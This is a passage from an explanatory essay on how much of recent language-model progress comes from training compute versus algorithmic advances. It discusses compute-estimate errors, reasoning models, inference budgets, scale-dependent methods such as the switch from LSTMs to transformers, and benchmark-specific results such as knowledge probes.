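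On the earlier hypothetical test B, compute's share of the gain was 67%. If researchers overestimated the later models' compute threefold, they would find 300-fold growth in compute instead of 100-fold and a compute factor of 3.3 instead of 10. Their estimate of compute's share would rise to 83%, even though the test scores were the same.

Random errors in compute estimates have the opposite effect. They scatter the points horizontally and flatten the fitted line, which lowers β and so raises the compute factor. Errors therefore don't always favour compute. Anthropic's disclosure concerns recent closed models whose compute outsiders overestimated. Those overestimates do favour compute, especially in comparisons that end with one of those models.

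MIRI's analysis of catch-up progress excludes proprietary models that lack good compute estimates. Its author would usually expect this to make progress look slower than it is.

### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year. The faster trend has continued. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

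Some of the jumps came with little or no new pretraining. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training V3's base model, and released it less than a month after V3. R1 scores 140, compared with 133 for V3. OpenAI's o1 scores about 14 points more than GPT-4o, although the two have nearly the same pretraining loss. It also scores 5 points more than GPT-4.5, a later and apparently much larger model without reasoning training.

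The speed-up appears on several measures, but not all. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described these three measures best. Reasoning models made a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

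The exception was WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line fitted its results best. The test allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The data also included only about a year from before reasoning models, so the researchers could have missed a change. They caution that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

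Progress accelerated at different times for different developers. According to nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the 2024 break was really a break in OpenAI's trend, and OpenAI then led the field for a while. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both breaks and simply reached Anthropic later. A method spreading from one company to another would produce this pattern, while a steady industry-wide rise in training compute would not.

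Comparisons between rival models are harder to interpret. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI in August 2025, a month after xAI released Grok 4, which scored 146.9. If GPT-5 took only a fifth as much training compute, it was far more efficient than Grok 4. But neither developer has published its training compute, so any such ratio depends on the kind of outside estimate that proved too high for Claude. The field's methods also can't improve fivefold in a month, so a gap of that size would mainly reflect a difference between the two companies. Mertens and colleagues found much larger differences among major developers' models.

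### Experiments with known compute

Researchers can avoid uncertain compute estimates by training the models themselves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. Better data improved performance as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and better model recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

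If the two factors multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The smaller factor is consistent with the argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. In these experiments, most of what researchers call algorithmic progress came from data.

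These results alone do not favour algorithms over compute. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the estimate cited earlier for notable models, it grew about 4,700-fold in six years and would account for 69% of the combined growth. The experiments covered only pretraining, at a scale millions of times below the frontier, where some methods may save less than they do in large models. Algorithms account for a majority only if one adds large gains from later training, which are the hardest to separate from another kind of compute.

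### The compute in longer answers

A reasoning model writes out steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, and a longer chain uses more inference compute. Critics of the algorithmic view argue that much of the recent improvement on mathematics and coding tests came from this extra compute.

In one comparison of one of the first reasoning models with its base model, reinforcement learning produced a modest gain at a fixed answer length. It also let the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, and the extra length produced a much larger gain. The reinforcement learning probably added only about 1% to the cost of training, but each long answer cost about 30 times as much to produce.

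OpenAI's launch charts for o1 allow a rough comparison between compute used for answering and compute used for reinforcement learning. They show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. A hundredfold increase in answering compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 1.4 log-odds per tenfold increase. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 0.7 log-odds per tenfold increase. A later chart that extended to o3 had a similar slope for reinforcement learning, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

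Based on the slope for compute used to answer questions, chains of thought 30 times longer would add about 2 log-odds, enough to raise a score from 20% to 66%, but the effect is very different on other tests.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, the researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five of the benchmarks. When the text became too long, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary. It could also submit new answers repeatedly, and in half the runs the researchers told it whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from its usual level, or the top of its usual range, to the largest tested. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

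| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
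| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large but imprecise, with margins of error of about 11 and 10 points. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were correct and 8.3 when they did not.

The small gains on the two coding tests have different explanations. The usual budget for TerminalBench was already large, and the researchers increased it by less than half. All six models were still improving at the limit, so the small gain does not mean that answering compute is unimportant, though any estimate of the gain per tenfold increase is very uncertain over such a short range. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro improved little even though its budget nearly doubled, and scores on HealthBench barely improved with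 625 times the usual budget. On a set of hacking exercises, one of two cybersecurity tests from earlier work, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

### How the gain enters the algorithmic term

Suppose log-odds depend on both training compute C and answering compute A:

log-odds = a + β × log₁₀(C) + γ × log₁₀(A) + δ × (later period)

Here γ is the gain from each tenfold increase in answering compute. If later models use H times as much answering compute as earlier ones and the researcher leaves A out, the regression has only one place to put the difference. The coefficient for the later period rises from δ to δ + γ × log₁₀(H), and the compute factor becomes

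M × H^(γ/β)

With H = 30, β = 1 and the AIME slope of γ = 1.4, the regression would overstate the compute factor by more than 100 times. If the same models, with the same training, were scored on a test with γ = 0.1, it would overstate the factor by only 1.4 times.

The regression needs a separate term for answering compute, with its own slope, because adding answering compute to training compute would hardly change the total. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to write 10 million tokens, which is one fifty-millionth of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers and benchmark operators often do not publish the data needed to estimate this term.

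The error is largest when a test rewards long search and later models received much larger budgets. Competition mathematics, research mathematics and hacking exercises are likely cases. Long coding tasks are too if the budget grew between the models compared, although the SWE-Bench Pro result suggests that further increases may eventually help little. The error should be small on medical conversations like those in HealthBench, and on any test where all the models answer briefly. MIRI's estimate of a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score probably includes some of this error.

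### Whether using long answers is an algorithmic advance

Supporters of the algorithmic view reply that extra tokens do little for a model unless it has been trained to use them. Anson Ho of Epoch AI counts the first reasoning models as software progress, along with the switch to transformers. On this view, developers could always have let older models generate 30 times as many tokens, but they lacked a training method that made the extra tokens useful.

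The reply has force, but it does not make the whole gain algorithmic. A hypothetical test shows why:

| | Short answers | Answers 30 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 20% | 25% |
| After reasoning training | 30% | 66% |

The total gain, from 20% to 66%, is about 2 log-odds. Training accounts for 26% of it if the developer improves training before lengthening the answers, and 86% if the answers are lengthened first. The order matters because most of the gain appears only when both changes are present. A Shapley decomposition would attribute 56% of the gain to training, while a regression that omits answering compute attributes all of it to training.

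Crediting the training method makes sense if the goal is to identify what researchers discovered. But an estimate of what the same models could do if chips were scarce has to count the 30-fold increase in answering compute, because the models use it on every question.

The results of McFadyen and colleagues support part of the reply. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the main experiment, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones, so newer models seem better at using long answers. A further comparison gave all models the same maximum budget on any given benchmark. Newer models still solved more tasks than older ones on all six benchmarks, and on four they needed fewer tokens for the tasks they solved. Larger budgets cannot explain those gains. Better training methods could, but so could more training compute, which the study did not measure.

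## The case that the split has no single value

Estimates that favour compute and estimates that favour algorithms usually both assume that a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale, so it shifts the line relating performance to compute without changing its slope. But some methods, which researchers call scale-dependent, make the line steeper, so they help large models more than small ones. When a developer adopts one of these methods and also uses more compute, part of the improvement occurs only because both changed. There is then no unique way to divide the improvement between compute and algorithms, and any percentage depends on the reference point chosen.

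### Why the order of the changes matters

Suppose a model's performance is k times the number of tenfold steps between 10²⁰ FLOP and its training compute C:

performance = k × log₁₀(C / 10²⁰)

Better methods raise k from 0.10 to 0.15, and the leading developer raises compute from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP. Performance rises from 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 to 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, a gain of 0.55. The table shows how this gain splits between methods and compute under each order of applying the two changes, followed by the Shapley average of the two splits.

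| | Gain from compute | Gain from methods | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute changes first | 0.30 | 0.25 | 55% |
| Methods change first | 0.45 | 0.10 | 82% |
| Shapley average | 0.375 | 0.175 | 68% |

More compute alone would have added 0.30, and better methods alone would have added 0.10. The other 0.15, more than a quarter of the gain, required both. The Shapley average assigns half of it to each cause. If the methods had only shifted the line, this remainder would be zero and all three rows would match.

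The compute factor also grows with the amount of training compute. To reach the same performance, the old methods need 1.5 times as many tenfold increases in compute, starting from 10²⁰ FLOP, as the new methods. A model trained with the new methods and 10²² FLOP is two tenfold increases above that starting point, so the old methods need three, or 10 times the compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, they need 7.5 instead of five, or 316 times the compute.

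### Small gains in small models

The main evidence for scale-dependent methods comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised a year later. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote both of the main studies in favour of compute, supervised the project. The researchers wanted to know which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024.

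They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one feature of a system to see how much worse it performs. They took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A better way of keeping the network's internal signals in a stable range raised efficiency the most, by 87%. A newer rule for updating the parameters raised it by 67%, and a newer way of encoding word order by 44%. The other changes each raised it by less than 20%.

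These gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for four of the changes implies a 3.55-fold reduction in compute. But when the researchers built a transformer with all four older components, it needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. An old component can perform badly in an ablation simply because it doesn't suit the newer parts around it. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original.

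The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before transformers. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach the same loss. They multiplied this by estimates from other studies: twofold for mixtures of experts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 76, which is 290 times smaller than the estimate they were trying to explain.

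### Two changes that grow with scale

To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. In every case, the loss followed a power law above a floor of 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model can avoid:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

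The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers therefore improve with compute at almost the same rate, while the LSTM improves more slowly. To match the modern transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute.

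The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. The 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues implied that most extra compute should go into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and text as C^0.27, where C is compute. The 2022 Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and used it to calculate how much compute the older rule wasted, without training models to test the correction. By their calculation, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46 at 10²⁵.

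For 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as the 2023 compute budget, their estimates are:

| Change | Compute factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the older scaling rule | 352 |
| Older scaling rule to Chinchilla | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but it leaves out better data and tokenizers. Multiplying it by the small-scale comparison's estimates for these would reduce the gap to a factor of about 1.4.

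This close agreement is weak evidence, because the total depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and that the first version of the study extended their trend by more than five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the exponents can therefore change the total greatly. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they let the whole curve move.

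The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in all these cases, so that conclusion is more secure than the size of the total. It still depends on the LSTMs being well tuned. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap.

### Progress relative to what?

When savings grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over transformers without a mixture of experts stays at a factor of two.

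*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simpler case. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only scaled them up until 2025, while the transformer's advantage grew tenfold. The usual method would show a further tenfold algorithmic gain, about 39% a year, even though nobody improved an algorithm after the switch. Crediting all of that gain to compute would be just as misleading, since the same compute would have produced much less with LSTMs.

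Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much algorithmic progress there would have been without more compute, using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. With the historical growth in compute, methods became 21,400 times more efficient over about eight years, with efficiency doubling about every seven months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they would have become 155 times more efficient, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

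The difference matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP and ban research on better algorithms, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Forethought argues that if much of that fall depended on larger training runs, a cap would work better than its supporters expected and the ban would be less necessary.

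But the 155-fold figure could understate what researchers would have achieved with fixed compute. They knew training runs were growing, so they had reason to look for methods that work well in large models. If they had expected no more compute, they might have put more effort into improving small models.

Developers have made small models much cheaper to train. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit algorithmic progress with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, in the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. A similar project, nanochat, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 1/600 of the original cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough guess at the sources: sixfold from cheaper hardware,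 eightfold from better data, fivefold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware. If that is about right, data contributed the most, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so their results are weak evidence of how it affects small models.

### Other methods that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a constant twofold compute saving, but Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grows with scale. One estimates a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP, and the other a twentyfold saving at only 10²⁰ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, multi-query attention, which saves memory, also matters more in large models, whereas layer normalization, which stabilises training, has helped models of all sizes.

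Some methods become less useful with scale. Forethought describes research in which filtering out poor training text helps when compute is scarce, but with enough compute it is best not to filter. Reinforcement learning for reasoning probably becomes more useful with scale, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving at a much lower level. No one has published a curve showing how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, so this method, the largest recent advance in training, cannot yet be included in a calculation like the one by Gundlach and colleagues.

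Scale-dependence also can't explain progress that happens without scaling. Ho notes that capabilities had recently improved over a year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is a more likely reason.

### How a benchmark sets the reference point

Researchers who measure loss can choose the scale at which they compare two methods. They have less choice when they use a benchmark, because an easy test can distinguish only between small models and a hard test only between large ones.

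In the example where k rises from 0.10 to 0.15, three tests that separate models at different levels of performance would give very different compute factors:

| Level the test separates | Compute needed, old methods | Compute needed, new methods | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (easy test) | 10²² | 10²¹·³ | 4.6 |
| 0.50 (medium test) | 10²⁵ | 10²³·³ | 46 |
| 0.75 (hard test) | 10²⁷·⁵ | 10²⁵ | 316 |

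All three factors are correct comparisons of the same two methods. A researcher who used only the easy test would find that methods had improved modestly, while one who used only the hard test would find a gain almost 70 times larger.

Something similar happens within the data of Mertens and colleagues. They split the major developers' 122 models at the median training compute and ran the regression on each half. Dividing the coefficient for the last period by the compute slope, as before, gives the shared progress in each half:

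- Smaller models: 10^(0.257 / 1.096) ≈ 1.7
- Larger models: 10^(0.799 / 0.467) ≈ 51

With the slopes held fixed, moving each period coefficient by one standard error gives ranges of about 0.6 to 4.6 and 13 to 195. Each half has only 61 models, so these numbers are too uncertain to use as rates, but they show how far apart two estimates can be even when they come from the same test, group of developers and method. Much of the difference arises because scores rise less with each tenfold increase in compute among the larger models, whereas in the hypothetical example better methods made the line steeper.

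In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues looked for the pattern more directly by grouping models into narrow bands of capability and measuring how fast the compute needed to reach each band fell. The yearly reduction was fivefold in the lowest band, 300- to 400-fold in two somewhat higher bands, and only twofold in the top two. If scale-dependent methods had dominated, the reductions should have grown toward the top. But each band contained between six and 12 models, and Ho and colleagues consider this approach quite unreliable. They also had too few frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute to test, as they had wanted to, whether better methods raise capability more at larger scales.

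### Has the compute slope changed?

If better methods made the line steeper, the compute slope should rise over time. Mertens and colleagues found no significant rise in the robustness check described earlier. The slope was 0.642 in the first period, and the estimated increases were 0.128 in the middle period (standard error 0.169) and 0.160 in the last (standard error 0.193).

The 95% confidence interval for the last increase runs from about −0.22 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with anything from a one-third fall in the slope to an 84% rise. If the slope had really risen by half, as k does in the example, the test would have found a statistically significant change only about 38% of the time, given its standard error of 0.193. The rise would have had to be about 84% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

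A change too small for the test to detect could still matter. If the slope rose from 0.642 to 0.802, the compute factor would grow by 1.8 times with each tenfold increase in compute. It would be about eight times larger at GPT-4.5's estimated compute than at Llama 2 70B's. The test result is therefore not a good reason to assume a single factor across that range.

This result also doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because the models in the sample date from October 2022 onward, after the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the slope barely changed between 2017-style and modern transformers, although they measured loss in very small models, whereas Mertens and colleagues used a knowledge test. Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of reference point matters most for comparisons that reach back before 2022. The problem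 may be smaller for later models, but the data are too imprecise to rule it out.

### Measuring every few months

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) accepts that scale-dependent methods inflate estimates of algorithmic progress but argues that the error is small if developers measure progress often enough. He wants to know whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI software while compute stays roughly constant. For that purpose, a gain that appears only when compute grows should not count.

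Davidson illustrates the point with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger training run, the company can train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the factor is 2.5. Under the share formula, compute accounts for 48% of the year's progress in the first calculation and 55% in the second. This difference is much smaller than the one between 55% and 82% in the earlier example.

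The switch from LSTMs to transformers shows why the interval between comparisons matters. Its benefit depended more on scale than that of any other change Gundlach and colleagues measured. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is multiplied by about 1.3 in six months, 1.7 in a year and 27 in six years. A developer that updates its comparison every few months also stops using the LSTM as a reference soon after adopting the transformer, so later estimates no longer include gains from that switch.

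This solution works best for the companies, which can train a new method at last year's scale and have the scaling curves for their old methods. Davidson guesses that companies already measure progress in roughly this way, and asks them to publish the results. Outside researchers have only the models that developers release, and a short interval leaves them with few models and little change to measure. They could multiply a series of short-interval gains to cover a longer period, but the product would describe progress along the actual path of compute growth. It would not show how much progress the same methods would have produced if compute had grown more slowly.

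## Which skills the benchmark tests

The best-known estimates in favour of compute use MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge of academic subjects. Other skills may respond to compute differently. For example, a model can't work out a date it never learned, but further training can teach even a small model to solve equations more reliably. If compute matters more for some skills than for others, researchers who apply the same method to the same models will attribute different shares of performance to compute on benchmarks that test different skills.

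### The same analysis on a mathematics test

Mertens and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They repeated their MMLU-Pro analysis with MATH Level 5, the hardest level of a collection of competition problems:

| | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 809 | 785 |
| Compute factor for shared progress | 7.5 | 11 |
| Efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles | 41-fold | 186-fold |
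| Compute's share of the top model's performance, first period | 77% | 75% |
| Compute's share of the top model's performance, last period | 88% | 73% |

They suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. That would explain both the larger gains and the wider spread, since models developed with that focus would improve more than the others.

The difference in shared progress is well within the uncertainty of the MMLU-Pro estimate, whose range was about 5 to 14. With the same growth in frontier compute, it would also lower compute's share of the combined growth only from 81% to 78%.

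Mathematics performance seems to respond to compute at least as much as performance on MMLU-Pro does. A simple curve through the raw scores is about a fifth steeper for MATH Level 5, but it doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of release date.

The wider spread between models is more striking, but part of it may come from very low scores. Small models from this period often solved only a few per cent of the problems, and on the log-odds scale a rise from 1% to 3% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 75%.

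The frontier shares are the hardest figures to compare. The best model in mathematics need not be the best on MMLU-Pro, so the compute behind the top score may have grown by a different amount. The MATH scores also come from different sources. Hugging Face showed each model four worked examples before a question, while Epoch AI, which supplied the scores of 11 proprietary and large open models, showed none. If the lack of examples lowered those 11 scores, it would have flattened the compute slope but also made later models look worse, so the direction of the error is unclear. Mertens and colleagues think the mismatch matters little because they use MATH only as a robustness check. It matters more for a comparison between skills, because models like these 11 set the top score.

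### The best score attainable with a given amount of compute

A regression of this kind describes the average model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how well the best models do at each level of compute. They combined about 5,000 existing results with more than 2,000 models that they evaluated themselves, and fitted an S-curve for each benchmark:

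attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀(C))

Here C is the compute used to pretrain the base model, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The constants y₀ and L set the bottom and height of the curve. The researchers fitted the curve so that about 98% of models with a given amount of compute score below it. They did this by weighting errors for models above the curve 49 times as heavily as equal errors for models below it (0.98 against 0.02).

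They avoided using the highest score at each level of compute because a single odd model could determine it. One model based on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. The highest score also tends to rise simply because people release more models.

The table gives the attainable scores at 10²⁴ FLOP. The skill labels largely follow *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) and are approximate, since most tests need more than one skill.

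| Benchmark | Main skill | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise, checkable instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Multi-step logical reasoning | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about written stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

These levels mostly reflect how hard each test is and how easy its answers are to guess. They don't show which skill depends most on compute. Determining that requires checking whether the score attainable with a fixed amount of compute changes as methods improve.

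### Which limits moved

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. If methods had not improved, about 2% of the newer models should have scored above the old curve.

On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the proportion stayed within two percentage points of that target. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many newer models exceeded the old limit, especially in the earliest comparison.

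A limit that does not change over time implies a compute factor of about 1 for the best methods, so any further rise in the top score would have to come from compute. For MMLU-Pro, this agrees with the regression by Mertens and colleagues, in which all the shared progress came before July 2024. But the two studies rely heavily on the same leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

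The MMLU-Pro limit had clearly moved before then. Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, was trained with 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly the amount in the table. It scored 30% after adjustment for guessing (about 37% before), well below the 56% that later models could reach.

The check for stability is also rather loose. Only 2% of models should exceed the limit, so an error of two percentage points allows that share to double. The check counts how many models exceed the limit but doesn't show by how far. The periods after the first cover only nine months.

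Results were similar when Zhang and colleagues extended the test to 2,400 models missing from the leaderboard, some from as late as March 2026. The old limits held on every benchmark except MATH Level 5, where the limit rose for models with a lot of compute but hardly at all for small ones. A method that works better at larger scale would produce this pattern, and reinforcement learning for reasoning is an obvious candidate. The improvement in mathematics therefore came from better methods, but those methods may have needed large models to work.

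Most of this improvement probably came after pretraining. Base models already score close to the limit for their compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where later training makes up much of the difference. Because Zhang and colleagues count only pretraining compute, any gains from extra compute that developers spent on later training look like the result of better methods.

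The researchers also examined public results for frontier models, many of them closed. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition did not. This sample is much smaller, and developers have not published the compute for many of the models.

### What small models can reach

Zhang and colleagues then replaced compute with the number of parameters and estimated the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters. That score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in their data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. They conclude that scale still limits knowledge, while small models can nearly match large ones in mathematics.

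The second half of that conclusion depends on how one measures the advantage of size. In the later period, size had a larger effect on log-odds for MATH Level 5 (0.76 per unit of log parameters) than for MMLU-Pro (0.47). With natural logarithms, going from 13 billion to 130 billion parameters would raise the MMLU-Pro score from 52% to 76% but the MATH score only from 94% to 99%, because few points remain to be gained on MATH.

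These figures also don't hold compute fixed. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and training it on 15 trillion takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴. If developers trained later models of this size on more text, part of the rise on both tests came from compute.

### Obscure facts and model size

If knowledge is the skill most closely tied to scale, the effect should be clearest on facts that a model can't infer. Researchers have estimated from experiments that each of a language model's parameters can store roughly two to four bits of factual information. A model can't work out from general principles what year a particular university opened. Even if it can narrow the date to a 500-year range, it must store about nine bits to identify the year (log₂ 500 ≈ 9). Better training can't remove that requirement, so the number of obscure facts a model recalls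 puts a lower limit on its size.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this idea with 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. An easy question asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*. A harder one asks when the National Pingtung University of Education opened, and many of the hardest ask about the work of little-known computer scientists. Li set each question's level by which of six models, ordered from small to large, could answer it. This builds some relationship between score and model size into the test, although the fit predicted each model almost as well when Li excluded that model from the fit.

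In the first version of the paper, the logarithm of parameter count accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among 89 open models. In a revised version covering 93 models, the figure is 91%, and each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score.

Li also compared the probes with four standard tests, using developers' published scores. The last column shows how much scores changed with release date among models of equal size.

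| Test | Models | R² with log parameters | Change at fixed size (points per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's probes | 93 | 0.910 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.904 | +0.03 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 30 | 0.705 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.689 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.520 | +1.99 |

Factual recall at a given model size barely changed, while scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 24 points a year. The comparison with SimpleQA is weak because it includes only ten models. The rise on GPQA Diamond may also come partly from longer answers, which help little with recall. In 30 pairs of models that differed only in whether they reasoned before answering, reasoning raised scores on the probes by an average of 2.3 points.

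### The dispute over the densing law

Li presents the flat trend as a refutation of the "densing law", which Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed to describe how quickly small models catch up with larger, older ones. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

The effective parameter count is the size a reference model would need to get the same score. To estimate it, the researchers trained small reference models (5 million to 800 million parameters) and worked out how loss on the test answers falls as models grow. They then used larger open models to relate that loss to benchmark scores. Across 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, about four months after Mistral-7B, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched its performance with 35% of the parameters.

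If the same law applied to Li's probes, scores at fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. In a sample of 100 models with known dates, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

Benjamin and Lawrence reproduced the first version of Li's analysis in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026). The flat trend held in all their checks, including those with separate terms for each developer and each model family. But they reject the claim that this trend refutes the densing law. Xiao and colleagues measured density with one knowledge test, MMLU, and four tests of logic, mathematics and programming. They didn't set out to measure recall of obscure facts. Scores on tests like theirs improved at fixed size, as Li's comparison shows for MMLU. The two results are compatible if small models have become much better at reasoning without storing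 more facts.

Benjamin and Lawrence also found that Li had overstated the fit. The original scoring rule subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Small models often guess, so their scores at the harder levels should have been negative. Li's code raised negative scores to zero, even though the paper said it did not. Without that adjustment, R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815. Benjamin and Lawrence also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers or places shared a name.

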